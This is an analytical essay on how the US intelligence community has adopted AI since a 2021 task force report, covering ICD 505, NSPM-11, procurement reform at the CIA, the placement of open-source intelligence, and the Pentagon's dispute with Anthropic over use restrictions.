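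AI strengthens the objection. The people in a large file used to have some practical protection, whatever the law allowed, because nobody had time to read most of it. Software that reads the whole file removes that protection and can combine scattered records into a detailed account of one person's life.

In response, the task force proposed an Open Source and Civil Liberties Initiative led by the ODNI's civil liberties office (R100). It would find ways for agencies to use public data that may include Americans' information, identify which rules needed updating, and make sure the changes respected individual rights. In planning this review, the task force assumed that the agencies should have the data. It left open the hardest question, whether there are searches they should not make even when the data is for sale.

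ODNI's *Policies* page now lists a 2024 framework for commercially available information, though it says intelligence community policies are under review. Federal News Network reports that a later sourcing standard builds on this framework and covers how officers should cite AI-generated material.

### The rules on AI now

Avril Haines, O'Sullivan's former co-chair, signed the main directive on AI in January 2025, three days before leaving office as Director of National Intelligence. The directive, the ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, audit it periodically and enter each model in a central registry. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to reject the AI's findings. Agencies should tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced what they are reading, unless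 security prevents it. These rules cover much of what the task force wanted from R98 and R101.

ICD 505 also limits training to synthetic or lawfully obtained data and calls for separate guidance on using AI to analyse Americans' information. But it took its minimum rules on risk from NSM-25, a Biden memorandum, and the framework that accompanied it. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). ICD 505's requirements for testing and audits formally remain, but an important part of its risk rules refers to a rescinded policy.

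NSPM-11 still requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new governance policy and 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods. Not all of these methods have to be made public.

Opinions differ on how big a change this is. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. That is consistent with CIA director John Ratcliffe's statement that the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that he saw no "dramatic break" and approved of the emphasis on testing.

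Shanahan's reading is reasonable on testing, but NSPM-11 removes more of the protections for privacy. The privacy group EPIC points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the framework published with NSM-25 banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others, and that NSPM-11 has no equivalent. EPIC also objects that the new text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the law protects many non-citizens too.

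NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but agencies already had to obey the law, and the dispute is mostly about searches that may be lawful. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide where the limit lies. Anthropic had tried to set a limit by contract, refusing to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nguyen wants Congress to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, along with the rules on testing and accountability.

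Congress has already set testing rules by statute, which a president can't rescind by memorandum. The text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* requires the director's policies to cover continuous monitoring, audits, tests against attack, and when to retrain or retire a model. Amendments in December 2025 added testing standards proportionate to risk and required each agency head to track how well the agency's AI performs.

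The independence that the task force wanted from R97 is less evident in these rules. NSPM-11 gives the NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, a role in joint red-team exercises with companies, but the NSA itself uses the technology. Under ODNI's directive, each agency also audits its own systems.

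## Whether culture and procurement are what hold adoption back

The task force blamed the slow adoption of AI mainly on the agencies' culture rather than on the technology. CSIS describes that culture as resistant to change, reliant on traditional methods and averse to risk.

Some of this comes from how careers work. An AI project needs money and support for years, but senior leaders often stay in a post for only two or three, so the leader who takes the risk may leave before the project produces results. Staff can also suffer when an experiment fails, but nobody is held responsible when the agency doesn't buy a useful tool.

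Adoption is also held back because analysts and their managers trust secret reports more than open sources, where the task force expected AI to succeed first. Many see no clear gain from new tools, and learning to use them takes time away from studying languages and building regional expertise. Some have been offered so many products that they no longer see the value of any. The data scientists who could adapt the software often work outside the teams that would use it.

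Much of what the task force called culture is a matter of incentives. A contracting officer who approves software that leaks secrets will be blamed for it, but if the officer delays a useful tool for two years, nobody can point to the warning an analyst missed as a result. Caution is sensible under those incentives, and leaders can change them without first changing anyone's attitudes.

### How a tool reaches an analyst

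Suppose a company sells software that ranks incoming reports. Someone in the agency first has to write down what it needs, and contracting staff choose a supplier and agree terms. Security staff examine the software and decide whether it may run on a classified network. Engineers connect it to the agency's data, and analysts then decide whether to use it. Many tools do well in a trial but never get into everyday use, a gap people in the business call the "valley of death".

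The task force gave two examples of delay. One software firm said it waited 10 months between winning a contract and being on contract, which presumably means being able to start work. Another said 2.5 years passed between the agency's requirements and the first delivery. Vendors have an incentive to complain about delays, and the task force did not say how typical these were.

The CIA's own account suggests they were not unusual. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that before he became director, the agency took up to 24 months to buy new technology for general use, and then at least nine more to assess its security. On those figures, buying took most of the time. Abolishing the security assessment would have cut the total by only about 27%, although security requirements can also slow buying.

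Faster contracts would not remove every delay. Agencies often accredit software only for themselves, so a tool that one agency has approved may need approval again at the next. They label data by different standards, sometimes within a single agency, and store it in systems that can't exchange it. They also keep networks apart for security, so a tool that needs both commercial satellite images and secret reports has to work across that separation. Today's language models need less labelled data than the software of 2021, so labelling is probably a smaller obstacle now, but the models still need access to the files.

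### The task force's remedies

The task force thought the agencies made too little use of their existing legal powers to buy quickly. It proposed a review to get more out of those powers (R48) and training for contracting officers in how to use them (R51). It also wanted agencies to give users early versions of software and improve them from feedback, instead of waiting for a finished product (R56). An agency loses less if it has to abandon an early version. But even an early version needs security approval before it can be used with secret files, so this approach would be quickest with open data.

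R47 is the most interesting remedy because it deals directly with the incentives. It calls for a risk framework that counts the harm from doing nothing as well as the harm from failure. Suppose a nine-month security assessment cuts the chance of a serious breach from 3% to 1%. If the tool is worth *b* a month and a breach would do *L* in damage, the delay loses 9*b* in benefits and the assessment prevents 0.02*L* in damage on average, so it is worth doing only if *L* is greater than 450*b*. The wait may not be justified for software that summarises foreign newspapers, but it almost certainly is for software that can read the files on the CIA's human sources, because a breach could get people killed.

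The task force did not explain how to estimate either side of that comparison. A vendor would exaggerate *b*, and a nervous security officer would exaggerate *L*. Even so, writing down both numbers would make it harder to assume that delay has no downside.

There was also a practical case for the task force's proposal to put the PDDNI in charge of innovation and make it the deputy's top priority (R45). The National Academies found that ODNI's science and technology offices reported to two deputies, which created "some unhelpful compartmentalization". But R45 would have given the PDDNI more responsibility than power. The agencies would still do most of their own buying, and on data sharing, for example, the task force could only suggest that the PDDNI "push" them to open their systems (R93).

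### Is culture really the main obstacle?

The task force was inconsistent about what most holds adoption back. In its summary, it says the primary obstacle is culture, not technology. In its chapter on analysis, it says the primary obstacles are both the limits of AI, which struggles to meet analysts' standards for explaining a conclusion, and the agencies' preference for traditional methods. In the chapter on collection, it suggests that adversaries' countermeasures may be the greatest obstacle there.

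These statements are partly compatible, because the headline covers every use of technology in the community, including cloud storage and machine translation, which already worked, while the chapter on analysis covers a harder task. But the culture argument is then weakest for all-source analysis, where O'Sullivan's task force most needed it. An analyst who rejects a tool because it can't show its evidence is applying the profession's written standards. And if analysts ignore software because it doesn't help them, the problem may be the software rather than the culture.

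The best evidence for the culture argument comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when agencies that had resisted remote and unclassified work found ways to do it within months. This suggests that habit and rules had been holding them back more than technology. The pandemic also made the consequences of inaction obvious, as R47 was meant to do. However, the task force itself praised the community as a leader within the federal government in adopting cloud computing, so the community's culture does not resist all new technology.

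In its 2020 study *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, the House Subcommittee on Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research blamed slow adoption on a culture that "often punishes risk", but also on secrecy, which it called necessary. The study is not fully independent support for the task force, which staff of the same House committee helped.

The case for buying slowly is that some of the security risks are real. A foreign service could tamper with a supplier's software, recruit one of its engineers or learn from its contracts what an agency is looking for. Opening systems to more vendors and more outside data gives that service more ways in. The task force accepted that such risks were serious but said agencies should manage them instead of trying to avoid them. It cited the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs human spies, as a model of combining boldness with close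 attention to security.

The comparison has limits. A failed operation can be a disaster for the agent and officers involved, but agencies work hard to keep the damage from spreading to other operations. A compromised tool with access to every analyst's files could expose many operations at once. The reply is therefore persuasive for tools that work on public data or a small set of files, but much less so for a system with such broad access.

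### Where to put open-source work

In 2021 the intelligence community's Open Source Center was part of the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation. None of the commissioners thought a centre inside one directorate of one agency could serve the whole government, and they considered three alternatives.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A new, independent open-source agency | Stays close to the community's daily work | Has to be built almost from scratch, and may still struggle in a culture that prefers secrets |
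| Move the centre to the State Department | Easier contact with companies and researchers, and readers who already use unclassified material | Open sources may stay marginal to the intelligence agencies |
| Make it a centre within the ODNI | Serves all agencies without belonging to one of them | The ODNI is meant to coordinate, not to run a large collection and analysis centre |

The task force could not agree on where to put open-source work, so it recommended a study (R25) and an interim lead at the ODNI (R26). The disagreement complicates the argument that culture holds adoption back. If the agencies' culture leads them to undervalue open sources, they might ignore a new agency, as the task force acknowledged. Moving the work to the State Department would avoid that culture but do little to change it.

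FedScoop reported that by June 2026 the CIA had turned the directorate into the Directorate of Mission Systems and removed its open-source and offensive cyber duties. Ratcliffe said that offensive cyber work now had its own mission center, but he did not say where the open-source work had gone. The change addresses part of the commissioners' complaint, but not the larger question of whether one agency should run open-source work for all the others.

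### What changed after 2021

Haines, O'Sullivan's former co-chair, became Director of National Intelligence within days of the report's publication. The measures from her tenure that most resemble its recommendations are rules: the 2024 framework on commercial data and the 2025 AI directive. It is much less clear whether she acted on its advice about procurement and culture. As her term ended, SCSP's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) warned that the agencies were still "not moving fast enough" to adopt AI and risked becoming irrelevant to policymakers. SCSP campaigns for faster adoption, but its complaint was almost the same as the task force's four years earlier.

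Procurement changed more visibly in 2026. On 9 February the CIA (2026) announced an acquisition framework with central vetting of vendors, quicker authorisation of software and a route for bringing in prototypes. Defense One (2026) reports that the framework is led by Efstathia Fragogiannis, who came from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and became the CIA's procurement chief in November. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community’s Acquisition Revolution*, outsiders welcomed the framework because start-ups had found contracting so slow and opaque that many gave up. Any average of how long purchases took would leave out the firms that gave up.

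On 30 June, Ratcliffe said that the CIA had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and was moving towards completing most acquisitions within six months. The first figure is hard to interpret because he gave no comparable count for earlier years and did not say how many of the products had reached analysts. MeriTalk attributed the purchases to the new framework, but the six months began several weeks before the CIA announced it. Ratcliffe also did not say whether the six-month goal includes the security assessment. If it doesn't, and the assessment still takes nine months, a new tool would take 15 months to arrive.

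Like the task force, Ratcliffe blamed a culture that had put process before speed. But he described changes to procedures and authority. The CIA cut steps and let people closer to the work make decisions. If those changes turn out to have worked, they will suggest that an agency can buy faster without waiting for its culture to change.

Across the community, much of the change so far consists of orders. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to update their procurement by 3 October 2026 so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Other parts of the memorandum resemble the task force's proposals, though nothing in it shows that the task force inspired them.

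| What the task force wanted | Closest later measure | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller use of fast-contracting powers (R48) | CIA framework, February 2026 | It covers one agency |
| Data shared across agencies (R92, R93) | NSPM-11 order to start joint exchanges of data and models | Whether agencies use them |
| A reserve of outside technologists (R86) | NSPM-11 order to begin setting up an AI reserve | Who joins, and with what clearance |
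| The PDDNI in charge of innovation (R45) | The director takes on White House AI policy, October 2026 | Who leads innovation inside the community |

The last measure is only loosely related to R45. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. This role gives the head of the intelligence community more influence over AI than the task force had imagined, but less time for the community's own problems, which strengthens the case for assigning those problems to the deputy.

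Congress has done more about testing AI than about buying it. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved an authorisation bill for 2027 that gives priority to AI and open-source intelligence (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). Committee approval is an early step and does not change the law.

### Whether AI companies will supply the agencies

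The task force warned that the agencies could no longer assume leading American technology firms would work for them. It expected some to refuse, and hoped that openness about how the agencies used AI would help others justify the work to their own staff.

The largest dispute since then, between the Pentagon and Anthropic, was different. Anthropic was willing to supply the Pentagon, but it limited use in domestic surveillance and ruled out use in lethal autonomous weapons, so the government cut it off.

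Courts have split over whether the Pentagon could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter its model to block work the contract allowed, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal. In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove the company's models from its systems and bar them from its work. The dispute may limit what analysts can use at the NSA and the National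 Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which, unlike the CIA, belong to the Defense Department.

The White House extended the Pentagon's position to the intelligence agencies in NSPM-11. The agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz connect these terms to the Anthropic dispute in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen points out that the government depends on technology it neither owns nor can replicate, which explains why it wants guarantees. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks what the country gains by losing the technology of a leading AI company.

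Both points are fair, and neither has much to do with the culture the task force described. An agency that buys quickly and welcomes new tools could still lose a good one because the government and the supplier disagree about its use. Part of R56 would reduce the damage by having agencies design a major system so that it could take AI from any vendor, which would make a model easier to replace. But if an agency needed nine months to assess the replacement, its analysts would still be without a model during that time.
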